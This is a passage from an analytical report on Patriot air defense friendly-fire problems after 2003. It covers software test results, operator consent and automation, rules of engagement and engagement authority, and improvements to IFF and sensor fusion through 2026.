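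DOT&E's report of the same title for 2006 describes the test. In August and September the soldiers fought simulated battles at Fort Bliss in Texas. In September, testers in Colorado checked how well Patriot exchanged information with other systems, and in November a unit operated Patriot continuously on a range at Fort Bliss. Three live firings, two at ballistic missiles and one at a cruise missile, all intercepted their targets. Further simulator work in early 2007 completed the test.

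The Army still had only one of the simulators that DOT&E wanted. This limited what the test could show about the new command post, which was meant to direct several batteries at once and compare what they detected. With a simulator that exercised one battery at a time, the test could not properly reproduce the exchanges between posts that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown. DOT&E also asked the Army to upgrade its simulators to model IFF and electronic jamming.

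Hawley's team, which was responsible for evaluating the human side, watched the unit prepare for the test from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not perform as well as they were supposed to.

Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent" in the test, as were the conditions that lead to them. Patriot dropped tracks, mismatched tracks from different sources, and lost its network connections. Many of the human errors of 2003 recurred, with similar results. Hawley does not say how many friendly-fire engagements there were, or how many happened under the new command arrangements, so an error rate cannot be calculated from his report and compared with the 2 in 11 of the war.

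The cause of the errors is also hard to identify because, as Hawley himself pointed out, how well the software appears to work depends partly on how well the crew is prepared. He also saw testers rewrite events to work around what the soldiers could not do, which made the results even less informative. The 2006 test is therefore good evidence that the Army had not solved the friendly-fire problem with those soldiers and that equipment, but much weaker evidence that the Fire Coordination Center was a bad idea.

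DOT&E's report for 2007 does not mention friendly fire. It found that Patriot met its requirements against some ballistic missiles but not others, and that its performance against cruise missiles and aircraft was "mixed." It also found a marked improvement since 2002 in how well Patriot worked with other air and missile defense systems, a weakness the reviews had criticized. Its findings on operators largely agreed with Hawley's. PDB-6 had increased the workload of some of them, and some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

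The two accounts don't contradict each other outright. DOT&E was measuring whether Patriot met its formal requirements, and its public report is only two pages long. Hawley was looking for a repeat of what happened in 2003. He also had a personal stake, because the changes he was evaluating followed from his own recommendations. Brooks and colleagues later adopted his interpretation of the test, but they relied on his report, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of what happened.

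### The conditional release and later tests

The Army has to approve a materiel release before it issues new equipment or software to units. A conditional release lets units have the product while its developers fix known faults. Hawley says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of PDB-6 on the promise that others would fix the problems later. He says the request for release contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly ignored the human errors and poor training seen in the test. Some of these problems resembled those the Army's board of inquiry had blamed for the shootdowns.

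Hawley attributes this to limits on the authority of the Army's independent evaluator. If a test reveals a hardware or software fault, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan, which the evaluator monitors. Training faults are the responsibility of other commands, which run the schools and the units, and the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to reply, so a promise to fix training later had no similar procedure behind it.

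By Hawley's account, the Army Evaluation Center concluded, much as DOT&E did, that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the current training standard. The disagreement was over whether this should delay the release. There was a reasonable case for going ahead, since PDB-6 contained fixes for the faults of 2003 and every month of delay would leave crews with the older software. But that case assumed the new version was safer in the hands of the soldiers who would get it, which the test had not established. Hawley does not report when the Army approved the release or what conditions it set.

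The next tests still found errors by both people and software. DOT&E's report for 2008 describes a trial in which Patriot tracked a realistic anti-radiation missile target and an operator classified it by hand. The trial revealed errors in the operators' procedures. The Army corrected the procedures and planned to check the corrections by firing at two more targets, but both targets failed soon after launch.

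Late in 2008 the Army ran ground tests of an updated version, PDB-6.5. As in 2003, Patriot misclassified targets and engaged some that it should not have, according to DOT&E's report of the same title for 2009. It also failed to engage some that it should have. In May 2009 the Army reviewed 102 critical tasks for Patriot soldiers and rewrote 46 of them, while 18 went untested.

The operational test of PDB-6.5, from November 2009 to July 2010, was a more realistic test of a battalion than earlier ones because it finally used two simulators together. The battalion could see a combined picture from two batteries, according to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* (2010). Performance improved against some kinds of threat and got worse against others. DOT&E was blunter about the operators than in 2007, finding that they had fallen further behind the system, whose complexity had "exceeded the current operator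 capabilities and training."

### Whether consent amounts to control

Weapon Safe ensures that a person acts before a missile launches, but not that the person thinks about the decision. A soldier who always presses the consent button delays the launch without adding any judgment. Hawley held that a crew has control only if it has enough information to understand the situation and enough expertise to interpret that information. Hawley concluded after 35 years that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

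Official rules have not specified how much thought an operator's consent requires. Hawley cites a US law that allowed strategic missile defenses to fire only after an "affirmative human decision," and he writes that systems such as Patriot have worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control." Nobody has clearly defined that requirement. In his experience, developers and commanders say it has been met even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console.

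Hawley and Mares describe the underlying problem as a catch-22. Designers automate a task because the computer does it better than a person, then leave a person to decide when the computer is wrong, even though that person usually has less time and no better data. A crew that repeatedly sees the computer get it right has good reason to expect the next request for consent to be sound.

Experiments from the 1990s suggest that the decision is hard even when crews try to think it through. Brooks and colleagues review work by Adelman and others, who gave Patriot officers and their assistants aircraft tracks with conflicting evidence about whether each aircraft was a friend or an enemy. Accuracy varied widely. In one study, crews judged the same aircraft differently depending on the order in which the evidence arrived. The order matters for Weapon Safe because the crew will often see the computer's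 symbol first and any reason to doubt it later.

In another of these experiments, 28 two-person teams worked on a Patriot simulator. Training them to communicate better did not improve their performance. Teams that had spent more hours working together did better, but only on the tasks they routinely practiced. The advantage disappeared when they faced unknown aircraft with conflicting evidence, the kind of case in which a consent control is needed. None of these studies tested Weapon Safe, and all came before the 2003 war, so they show why crews might consent wrongly but not how often they do.

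A pause did help the second F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, because the officers tracking it used the time to look at something other than its symbol. Weapon Safe gives every crew a similar pause, but training and commanders' expectations determine whether the crew uses it to check the track's speed or only to find the button.

### Distrust and mass attack

A crew can also mistrust the system too much. Hawley and Mares write that operators must walk "a fine line between blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust." Hawley's main example of the danger of mistrust is a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. He thinks such an attack clearly requires a high level of automation, because operators who insist on approving every step, or who supervise too closely, could be overwhelmed.

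Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that eight missiles appear at once, that the battery has 10 seconds to decide on each, and that one operator approves them one after another. These figures are invented, apart from the 10 seconds, which is roughly Hawley's figure for the Tornado. The number the operator can approve in time is the 10 seconds divided by the time spent on each track:

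- With 4 seconds per track, the operator approves two missiles and the other six get through without a shot.
- With 1 second per track, the operator approves all eight but has checked none of them.

To keep up with the attack, the operator has to stop checking each target before approving the engagement, and that check was the reason for requiring consent. A second operator or another battery would increase the number of targets that could be checked, but a larger attack would create the same problem. Approving all eight engagements with one action would bring the crew close to automatic mode again.

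Weapon Safe and automatic mode therefore differ most when the crew runs out of time. Under Weapon Safe, Patriot does not fire without the crew's consent, so the likely error is letting an attacker through. In automatic mode it fires anyway, and may hit a friendly aircraft, which is the likely error in that mode. Waiting for consent would usually have been safer in Iraq, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. It would be a poor choice for a battery facing dozens of missiles in a few minutes with no friendly aircraft nearby.

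If Weapon Safe is optional, a commander could switch between the two settings as the threat changed. Hawley suggests something similar when he says crews should learn from experience when to trust the system and when to watch it more closely. But a battery may get little warning of a mass attack, and friendly aircraft may be in the air when it comes. Everyone from the battalion to the van would also have to remember which setting was in force, which the tactical director failed to do on 2 April 2003.

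## Authority to fire at aircraft since 2003

An operator's consent is only the last approval before a Patriot launch. A commander well above the battery normally has to approve a shot at an aircraft first, while the battery can normally fire at a ballistic missile without asking anyone. US forces made much the same distinction before 2003. This distinction offers little protection to an aircraft that the software has labeled as a missile, which is what happened to both jets that Patriot shot down in 2003.

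The rules of engagement are secret. Commanders issue them in operation orders and in the special instructions that accompany the daily air tasking order. Doctrine, the general guidance from which commanders start, is partly public. The main public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which commanders must follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require something else. A new edition came out on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so the 2017 text is firm evidence only for earlier years. More detailed procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual shared by the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force. Downloading it requires an account on a US government network, and some of its appendices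 are on a classified network.

### Who holds the authority

The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, initially holds engagement authority and normally delegates it to an area air defense commander. That commander can pass it down to regional and sector commanders, each responsible for part of the airspace, and from there to a battalion or a single battery. The officer in charge of the air campaign can also be the area air defense commander, which helps explain how Air Force officers come to control Army missiles.

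The level of command that can authorize fire depends on the target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, authority to fire at enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or above, while authority to fire at ballistic missiles is delegated to the batteries. For cruise missiles and drones, it is delegated to short-range air defense units, so it is unclear what authority a Patriot battery has over those targets.

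The main reason for the difference is that ballistic missiles leave very little time to respond, so the Joint Chiefs want the decision to fire made at the lowest practical level. They also think the rules of engagement should normally allow immediate fire at any ballistic or cruise missile that US forces detect. In general, though, a command post should keep the authority to fire for as long as it can manage the battle properly.

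The Joint Chiefs separate engagement authority from two other powers. Identification authority is the right to declare an unknown track friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the right to tell a unit to prepare, for example by ordering a battery to track and target an aircraft. A battery with orders to prepare still needs permission to fire. By Hawley's account, the equipment did not enforce this separation on 2 April 2003, when an order to prepare was enough to start an engagement.

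### Weapons control status and modes of control

Commanders can also restrict fire without ruling on each target by setting the weapons control status to hold, tight or free. Tight is the normal status, and under it a battery may fire only at aircraft that someone has reason to call hostile. Weapons free allows fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, which puts a friendly jet with a dead transponder at much greater risk.

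The area air defense commander sets the status, which can differ by area, by weapon, and between air-breathing targets (aircraft, drones and cruise missiles) and ballistic missiles. US forces generally announce changes by voice or text chat rather than over the data links, so a battery with poor communications could be following an old status.

A battery under centralized control must ask permission before each shot, while one under decentralized control may fire within its orders as a higher post watches. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe decentralized control as the normal mode for air and missile defense generally, but centralized control as the normal mode for engaging aircraft. A battery under weapons free and centralized control would still have to ask permission before shooting at an aircraft.

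Commanders also divide the airspace into zones. Surface-to-air missiles are normally responsible for engaging threats in a missile engagement zone, and fighters are in a fighter engagement zone. A joint engagement zone allows both to engage at once. The Joint Chiefs consider this appropriate only if commanders have great confidence in their shared air picture and enough control to keep the missiles from targeting friendly fighters.

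### Positive and procedural identification

Under weapons tight, authority to fire depends on whether an aircraft is classified as hostile, through either positive or procedural identification. Positive identification uses direct evidence of what the aircraft is or where it came from, such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting, its point of origin, or an authenticated position report that matches the radar contact. Procedural identification uses the aircraft's compliance with the agreed route, height and timing. An aircraft that complies counts as friendly, while one that doesn't may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it.

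Procedural identification can make up for a broken transponder. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, which should have helped identify it as friendly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want airspace plans to include procedures for the return of aircraft that cannot identify themselves. The Tornado could not, although its crew may not have known this.

Patriot can also assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs note that this saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but can lead to mistaken identity and friendly fire. They leave the commander to weigh the benefit against the risk. Against a large attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that might carry weapons of mass destruction, a commander may accept weaker identification, and more danger to friendly pilots, to keep any attacker from getting through.

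### Self-defense and lost contact

Unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This applies under every weapons control status, including weapons hold.

How far self-defense extends beyond the unit is less clear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include other US forces in the vicinity. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defense may or may not cover the defense of others, and special instructions normally settle the point. This matters for Patriot because it mainly protects other people. A battery can fire in self-defense at a missile diving at its own radar, but it may need delegated authority to engage one heading for a port several miles away.

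The permission to fire at missiles is broader still. In a note on weapons control status, the Joint Chiefs say a unit directly threatened by a missile of any type, "friend or foe," may normally engage it. This exception is important for anti-radiation missiles because the Joint Chiefs count air-launched missiles as air threats, along with aircraft. Without it, a battery might have to ask a sector commander for permission to defend its own radar.

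Under the 2017 definition, a battery operates autonomously when it has lost all communications with its headquarters, including voice, data link and chat. Its commander then takes full responsibility for engagements, under the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons control status and any earlier orders. The list of permitted targets does not widen, so under weapons tight the battery still may not fire at an aircraft merely because it is unknown. But the same few people now have to decide both whether the aircraft is hostile and whether to shoot, using only their own radar and what they heard before losing contact.

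The battery that shot down the Tornado would not have met this definition, because it could still reach its battalion by radio relay. Under the 2017 rules, it would normally have had to use that relay before firing at an aircraft, but not before firing at a missile that seemed to be attacking it.

### The manuals before and after the shootdowns

The U.S. Army's 1997 manual for Patriot units shows that strict control over shots at aircraft was already established policy before the war.

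| Subject | Army manual, 1997 | Joint doctrine, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft | Expect "tight centralized control" when friendly air forces have air superiority | Centralized control is normal, and a sector commander or higher normally keeps the authority |
| Ballistic missiles | Fight in automatic mode | Batteries normally hold the authority, and the rules should normally allow immediate fire |
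| Weapons control status | Hold, tight and free | The same three, with nearly the same definitions |
| Self-defense | Engagement criteria are among the air commander's procedures | An inherent right, with criteria in the area air defense plan |

The 1997 manual justified central control as a way to prevent fratricide. It allowed a Patriot force assigned only to missile defense, which was its role in Iraq, to fire at aircraft only when higher authority directed it and only if this did not distract from killing missiles. It also called the rules of engagement for enemy missiles "less critical" than those for enemy aircraft. This distinction made sense as long as targets were correctly identified as missiles or aircraft, because the sky over a battlefield is full of friendly aircraft and almost never contains a friendly ballistic missile.

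The 2017 text is more explicit about which level of command decides on each kind of target. The Army manual had also described "management by exception," in which air controllers step in to prevent forbidden engagements rather than try to direct every one. But the Army manual is a guide for battalions and batteries, while the 2017 text covers a whole theater and every service, so some of the differences may be unrelated to the shootdowns.

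*Joint Doctrine for Countering Air and Missile Threats* (1999), the joint edition in force during the invasion, is a closer match for the 2017 text. Its successor is dated 5 February 2007, according to *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2007), a notice from the Federation of American Scientists. The revision added a substantial discussion of identification, commitment and engagement. This is the clearest change in joint wording after the war, though its timing alone doesn't show that the shootdowns prompted it.

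### Whether the Air Force still approves every shot

Hawley wrote in January 2017 that restrictions like those of April 2003, when the Air Force withdrew all of Patriot's engagement authority, were still in place and that the Air Force "retains engagement authority for any Patriot shots." Taken literally, this conflicts with doctrine the Joint Chiefs published three months later, under which batteries normally hold the authority to engage ballistic missiles and always keep the right of self-defense.

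Both accounts might be accurate if a theater commander had imposed stricter orders than doctrine recommends, which the rules allow. More likely, Hawley was describing who holds the authority and the Joint Chiefs who normally uses it. An Air Force officer serving as area air defense commander could keep formal authority over every shot while approving some in advance, such as those at ballistic missiles heading for a defended area.

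Hawley's judgment of the 2003 order supports this reading. He thought the order had in effect taken Patriot out of the fight, and it is hard to believe that the United States kept its main defense against short-range missiles in that condition for 14 years. But this reading is an inference, because the orders that would settle the matter are secret.

Hawley and the Joint Chiefs agree that someone above the battery normally decides whether to fire at aircraft. This was already the usual arrangement in 2003, so it is not a major reform. Requiring outside approval to fire at missiles would have been a much bigger change, but that part of Hawley's statement has the least support in doctrine.

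### An aircraft and a supposed missile

Suppose that a US Patriot battery has working links to its battalion and is under weapons tight, with centralized control for aircraft. Two tracks approach. The computer has classified one as an aircraft, and it does not answer IFF. It has classified the other as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar. The scenario is invented, and real orders could differ, but the 2017 doctrine leads to these approvals:

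| Decision | Unidentified aircraft | Supposed anti-radiation missile |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hostile? | Whoever holds identification authority, assumed here to be the sector commander | No ruling needed if it directly threatens the battery |
| May the battery fire? | The sector commander or someone higher | The battery decides for itself |
| Who launches? | An operator in the van | An operator in the van, or the computer in automatic mode |

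When a Patriot crew tracks an aircraft, it reports the track to the battalion, which passes the request up to the sector commander's staff. The staff can check the flight schedule, ask the crew of an early warning aircraft what they see, or send a fighter to look. Under weapons tight, the Patriot crew may not fire unless someone finds a reason to call the aircraft hostile. Even then, the sector commander has to order the engagement through the battalion, so people outside the van make at least two decisions before the crew fires.

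If Patriot mistakes an aircraft for a missile, no one outside the van has to approve the launch. If the battery is using Weapon Safe, an operator must agree to the launch, but that operator may have only seconds to decide and sees a missile symbol.

If both tracks are friendly jets returning with dead transponders, they differ only in the label the computer gave them. Because of that label, a chain of people might recognize the first jet, while the second has only one crew, which already has permission to shoot.

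Tightening the weapons control status would not protect the second jet, because even weapons hold, the strictest setting, permits self-defense. A better link to the battalion would help only if the crew consulted the battalion, which the rules do not require.

A crew could also fire at a jet mislabeled as a ballistic missile, even if the supposed missile were heading for someone else, because a battery normally has authority to fire at ballistic missiles. This is close to what happened to the F/A-18, although the battalion was also involved and mistook the jet for a ballistic missile too.

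### Why rules for aircraft were not enough

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the Iraq war, so the rule on firing at them was already very strict. A further restriction would not have changed either friendly-fire shootdown.

Such rules still have some value. In Iraq, Patriot shot down no friendly jet that it had correctly labeled as an aircraft. Nobody knows how many bad shots the rules prevented, but removing them would have exposed many more pilots. They also matter more in a war where Patriot has to fight enemy aircraft as well as missiles, and the Defense Science Board expected such a war. But a jet can lose their protection if its label changes during flight. On 2 April, one battery's display relabeled the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and after that the jet's safety depended on the officers' caution.

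An aircraft mislabeled as a missile can be protected only by a check that also applies to missiles. The withdrawal of authority in April 2003 imposed such a check by referring every decision to fire to the Air Force. This might have saved the F/A-18, because an Air Force controller could have seen the early warning aircraft's report that the jet was friendly, but it also meant a dangerous delay in firing at real missiles.

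A more selective option would be to require more evidence before a crew fires at a supposed anti-radiation missile. Such a missile mainly threatens the battery itself, while a ballistic missile with a chemical warhead could kill many troops or civilians, so a commander could reasonably accept more delay before firing at an anti-radiation missile. Crews might have to compare the track with the return routes for friendly aircraft, for example, or consider whether any enemy aircraft in the area could have launched the missile. Such a change would have answered the British complaint about the self-defense rules.

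Any fix to the self-defense rule that failed to protect the Tornado would belong in the area air defense plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's template for that plan has a section for self-defense criteria, but the criteria commanders write there are not public, so the template does not show whether the United States fixed the rule.

The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to use every opportunity that time allows to resolve doubts about a track before a unit fires. The instruction is sensible, and it applies to missiles as well as aircraft, but it depends on the crew having doubts. Crews have little reason to doubt a missile symbol when the scope doesn't show how uncertain the computer's classification was.

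## Classification software and friend-or-foe identification, 2004 to 2026

The rules that restrict fire at aircraft do not protect a friendly jet once Patriot labels it a missile. Since 2003 the Army has tried to make the label more reliable through software releases called Post-Deployment Builds (PDBs), and to give crews better ways to identify whose aircraft they are tracking. *Patriot Modernization* (2016), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, found significant improvements in both areas. But Patriot still did not meet its requirements, and GAO thought the remaining gap could lead to anything from wasted missiles to another fratricide.

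GAO attributed the 2003 misclassifications to an incomplete air picture and a lack of links between individual batteries and other forces, so better classification software could be only part of the remedy.

| Release | Operational test | Reached units | Changes to classification and identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to early 2007 | Unclear | Fixes for errors seen in Iraq |
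| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | Unclear | Fewer changes than planned in 2004 |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | 2013 | Better tracking, including among debris |
| PDB-8 | September 2016 to November 2017 | From 2017 | Fixes for misclassification, false-track removal, fuller use of Mode 5 |
| PDB-8.1 | Planned for March 2022 | Planned for 2022 | Work postponed from PDB-8 |

### From the first fixes to PDB-7

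At first the Army treated the problems found in Iraq as part of its continuing work on Patriot. By the end of 2004 it had scheduled 28 flight tests over six years to check upgrades, according to DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*.

The U.S. Army also updates Patriot's Mission Tailoring Database between software releases to deal with immediate tactical concerns, according to its budget document *Patriot Product Improvement* (2019). If the database holds classification criteria, which the Army does not confirm, updates could limit those criteria to the missiles a particular enemy owns. That would address the British complaint that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

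PDB-6 was the first release written with the errors in Iraq in mind, but soldiers testing it in 2006 still had friendly-fire engagements. DOT&E's published findings do not establish how well it handled anti-radiation missiles, the type Patriot mistook the Tornado for. In its report for 2007, DOT&E called performance against them uncertain because it had too little data on whether Patriot's interceptors would destroy one. DOT&E also reported that the Army could not check its improved classification algorithms in a live firing that December because both targets failed. The tracking trial in which an operator classified the target by hand did not show whether the algorithms worked either.

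DOT&E repeatedly asked for a live firing at an anti-radiation missile. In 2016 the Army postponed the test until 2021 because it had no suitable target, and DOT&E's report for 2017 still listed the request as open. Fourteen years after the Tornado shootdown, the Army was still relying on models of such engagements that it had not checked by live firing.

In 2012, during the operational test of PDB-7, DOT&E was still asking for simulators that could model IFF. Testers could add live friendly aircraft, which carry real transponders. But without IFF, the simulated battles were a poor test of how a crew would treat a returning friendly jet that did not reply.

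DOT&E could not judge the overall performance of Patriot with PDB-6.5 against aircraft, drones or cruise missiles because it lacked data on how well the interceptors would destroy them. The missing data had no bearing on whether Patriot labeled these targets correctly, but without that data the test could not determine how well Patriot would do in the mixed air and missile war that the Defense Science Board expected.

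PDB-7 came with a new processor that could run more complex algorithms. GAO credits the release with better tracking, a better user interface and "debris mitigation," which lets Patriot keep following a target surrounded by fragments. Debris matters because Patriot can misclassify a fragment as a threat and fire at it.

According to DOT&E, PDB-7 did better than PDB-6.5 against some threats and worse against others. Some of the decline came from crew procedures that the Army had not properly tested beforehand. The details are classified. GAO's public summary still lists a limited ability to tell all aircraft, missiles and other objects apart, and commanders in the field were asking for that ability to be improved.

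PDB-7 also gave Patriot an initial ability to defend other units' radars against anti-radiation missiles, and in 2019 the Army was working to extend that ability. A battery in this role has to consider more tracks as possible anti-radiation missiles, including some that are not heading toward it. Unless classification also improves, Patriot will have more chances to mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado in 2003.

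### PDB-8 and PDB-8.1

The Army intended PDB-8 to prevent wrongful engagements by correcting misclassification, among other improvements. GAO reports that Congress recommended cutting the software funds requested for each year from 2013 to 2015 by at least half, nearly $200 million in all, and that program officials said they had moved some planned features to PDB-8.1 as a result.

One change dealt with false tracks. Chief Warrant Officer Eric Maule told the U.S. Army's news service in 2019 that Patriot had previously had difficulty recognizing electronic attack, in which an enemy's signals create targets that do not exist. PDB-8 detects the pattern of the attack and removes the false tracks from the operator's scope. Maule did not say whether the new algorithms also catch false tracks caused by interference from the coalition's own equipment, which was the suspected cause in 2003. Such a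 filter can also hide a real missile by mistake.

The upgrade also replaced the cathode-ray tubes in the battery's van and at the battalion with color touch screens. Maule thought they gave operators a better grasp of the situation. The Defense Science Board had asked for new displays to give operators more control, and a clearer picture helps with that. But neither GAO nor the Army mentions any indication of how likely the computer's classification is to be correct.

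According to DOT&E's report for 2016, Patriot did not always detect or classify targets correctly in the ground part of the development tests, which used mostly simulated targets. It also sometimes chose the wrong interceptor, such as a PAC-3 for an aircraft. In the operational test that followed, Patriot hit all five of its live targets, which were ballistic or cruise missiles. The Army had also planned to fire at an aircraft using countermeasures, but moved that firing to the PDB-8.1 tests. The five hits are good evidence that the interceptors work, but they reveal little about whether Patriot would avoid firing at a friendly jet.

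DOT&E concluded in 2018 that PDB-8 was at least as effective as PDB-7. It also found new problems in "human-systems integration," the fit between the equipment and its users. Its only recommendation that year was to fix them. The public report does not describe the problems, which could range from an awkward menu to something that affects how a crew reads a track.

Some crews had PDB-8 before DOT&E gave this assessment. Two battalions in South Korea began the upgrade in 2017. GAO had expected this only if the Army approved an urgent release to ease the strain on its units. By August 2019, nine of the 15 Patriot battalions had upgraded, and the Army planned to continue the upgrades through 2021.

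The Army's 2019 budget plan scheduled the next version, PDB-8.1, for the spring or early summer of 2022. The pandemic delayed its limited user test until March 2022, according to DOT&E's report for 2020. Release within a few months of the test's start seems unlikely. Batteries in 2026 may well be using PDB-8.1 or a later version, but a schedule from 2020 is weak evidence of that.

### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

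Mode 4 dates from the 1950s. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2011), the interrogator near the radar and the transponder on the aircraft each have a cryptographic device, and the code changed once a day. For the crew to see a reply, the transponder must have power, hold the right code and receive the interrogator's signal, and the interrogator must separate the reply from any others arriving at the same time. If any of these steps fails, the scope shows the aircraft as one that has not identified itself.

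A Raytheon executive told Aviation Today (2019) that Mode 4 had trouble identifying friendly aircraft at long range, especially in close formation. Raytheon sells Mode 4's replacement, but DOT&E also lists known shortcomings in Mode 4.

Mode 5 uses a more modern signal and changes its code every few seconds. It also makes several changes that matter to a Patriot crew:

- Each transponder waits a random time before replying, so that answers from aircraft flying close together do not overlap.
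- The aircraft can send its position, which helps match the reply to the right track.
- Before firing, a crew can send a "lethal interrogation," a last question that a transponder answers even if its pilot has left it in standby.

The last of these would help a pilot who had forgotten to switch the transponder on, but not one whose IFF had lost power, which the British board thought likely in the Tornado's case.

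Mode 5 was slow to arrive. Each service ran its own program, and DOT&E warned in an early report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, that the resulting equipment might not work together and might fail to prevent fratricide. In 2009 DOT&E reported false targets and "track swapping," a serious fault in equipment meant to match identities to aircraft. Patriot's own trials were also delayed. According to DOT&E, the Army could not test Mode 5 during ground tests in late 2008 because the Federal Aviation Administration was worried about some of the signals the interrogators could send. The Army later disabled the interrogators' ability to send those signals.

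The Navy's operational test in late 2011 showed a significant improvement over Mode 4, although bad weather cut the test short. DOT&E also found that operators had difficulty loading the cryptographic keys. Code loading had also been a weakness at the battery that shot down the Tornado, where nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

In June 2013, US and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties off the East Coast to test whether the various Mode 5 systems worked together. Most did, but DOT&E found that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system needed to make better use of lethal interrogation, and it wanted both retested. When the Army tested PDB-8 two years later, Patriot's IFF was worse than it had been under PDB-7. The new software interrogated aircraft too often, which was worrying because excessive interrogation had overloaded transponders in exercises before the Iraq war. The Army corrected the software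 and planned to verify the fix in the operational test. By 2019, Maule was describing "full Mode 5 integration" in Patriot.

US military aircraft reached an initial Mode 5 capability in 2014, according to Armada International. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Security Agency and NATO then required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020. Allies outside NATO prepared for the same date. Japan's army, for example, bought new interrogators for the "Mode-4 sunset," according to ASDNews' *Leonardo to provide Japan with further Identification Friend* (2020).

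In 2011 the Pentagon's arms-sales agency said that any dual Mode 4 and Mode 5 equipment sold abroad would at first work only in Mode 4. In a coalition, a battery that interrogates only in Mode 5 cannot tell an aircraft that still has only Mode 4 from one with a broken transponder.

### Recognizing an aircraft that does not reply

Non-cooperative target recognition is the attempt to identify an object from its radar echo alone. In general, a radar can do this by measuring how the echo is spread along the object's length, or by detecting the flicker that spinning engine blades add to the echo. The computer compares the measurements with stored examples of known types. The Army has not said which methods Patriot uses.

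This kind of recognition might catch errors like the two made in 2003. A jet engine has spinning blades, while a ballistic missile descending on its target has no engine running. An anti-radiation missile is also much smaller than a Tornado. Recognition needs no signal from the aircraft, so a failed transponder would not prevent it.

Radar recognition identifies the type of aircraft, not its owner. If both sides fly the same model, the crew may learn only that the track is not a missile, but even that would bring back the stricter rules for firing at aircraft. Recognition also depends on a good enough echo, which the radar may not get at long range or from some angles.

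The Army was adding this ability during the PDB-8 upgrade, and Maule said it would help prevent fratricide. He said operators can request the extra information about a target. A crew that already doubts a missile symbol can use it to check the symbol within seconds, but may never ask for it if they believe the symbol. The Army wanted to develop the technique further and planned to raise yearly spending on Patriot's identification improvements from $7.7 million in 2018 to $16.3 million in 2020. None of DOT&E's public Patriot reports from this period gives a separate result for the technique.

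### Sharing the air picture

To use the E-3's reports on the two F/A-18s in 2003, Patriot crews would have needed a good data link and software that could detect when two sensors were tracking the same object.

The main link is Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft, ships and ground units exchange tracks and messages. Problems with it continued after DOT&E saw improvement in the PDB-6 test. In the 2013 Mode 5 trial, some command posts could not pass on identifications because not every system had the latest Link 16 message format. An E-3 crew could in principle have received a valid reply from a friendly jet but been unable to send the result to a battery. The services planned to correct this with new software. In March 2016, a fault in starting the Link 16 network spoiled a Patriot demonstration, which then succeeded in July.

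The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a more ambitious answer, connects radars and launchers of different kinds directly to one network and combines their data into one picture. Under the older arrangement, a battery could fire at a target only if Patriot's own radar was tracking it. IBCS command posts are meant to replace those dedicated to a single weapon, including Patriot's vans.

GAO expected this to help prevent fratricide because data from more distant sensors would give commanders more time to decide, and IBCS could compare the sensors' classifications and resolve disagreements. If an object looked like an anti-radiation missile on Patriot's radar but another sensor had tracked it since it took off from a friendly base, the crew would have a reason to wait.

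In two tests, data from other sensors helped Patriot hit an enemy target. In November 2015 a Patriot battery used data from a Sentinel, a smaller Army radar, to destroy a low-flying cruise missile. In 2021 IBCS combined data from an F-35 fighter with other sensors' tracks to launch a PAC-3 at a stand-in for a cruise missile, according to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army Completes Missile Defense System Flight Test* (2021). Neither test tried the different task of using such data to call off a shot at a friendly aircraft.

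Combining sensors can also spread a mistake. If the software mistakenly merges two objects' tracks, it may label a missile as a friendly aircraft or an aircraft as a missile. Where IBCS combines different types of radar, it should still do better than the three Patriot posts did on 2 April 2003, because a fault in one type is less likely to appear in the others.

A link separate from IBCS lets Patriot fire on data from THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. In the link's first live firing, in February 2020, both interceptors missed because of an error in a new process for updating the missiles' software. Laboratory checks had not found the error because the laboratory loaded the software differently. A second attempt in October succeeded. The error did not involve aircraft identification, but it shows that an upgrade can introduce a fault that ground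 testing does not reveal.

In 2016 the Army expected to field IBCS first in fiscal 2018 and to finish converting its Patriot battalions in 2025. In August 2019 it was still waiting for a limited user test, planned for the following spring. Its budget request for 2024 said Patriot software work was partly for "convergence" with IBCS, according to HigherGov's *Patriot Product Improvement*. The program was well behind its original schedule, so these plans don't reliably show how many battalions had converted by 2026. A battalion that has not converted still depends on Patriot's own vans and data links.

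### Silent aircraft and rare errors

Better IFF makes a missing reply stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but not proof. Airliners carry civil transponders, which do not answer Mode 5, and the transponders on friendly military aircraft will sometimes have the wrong code or no power.

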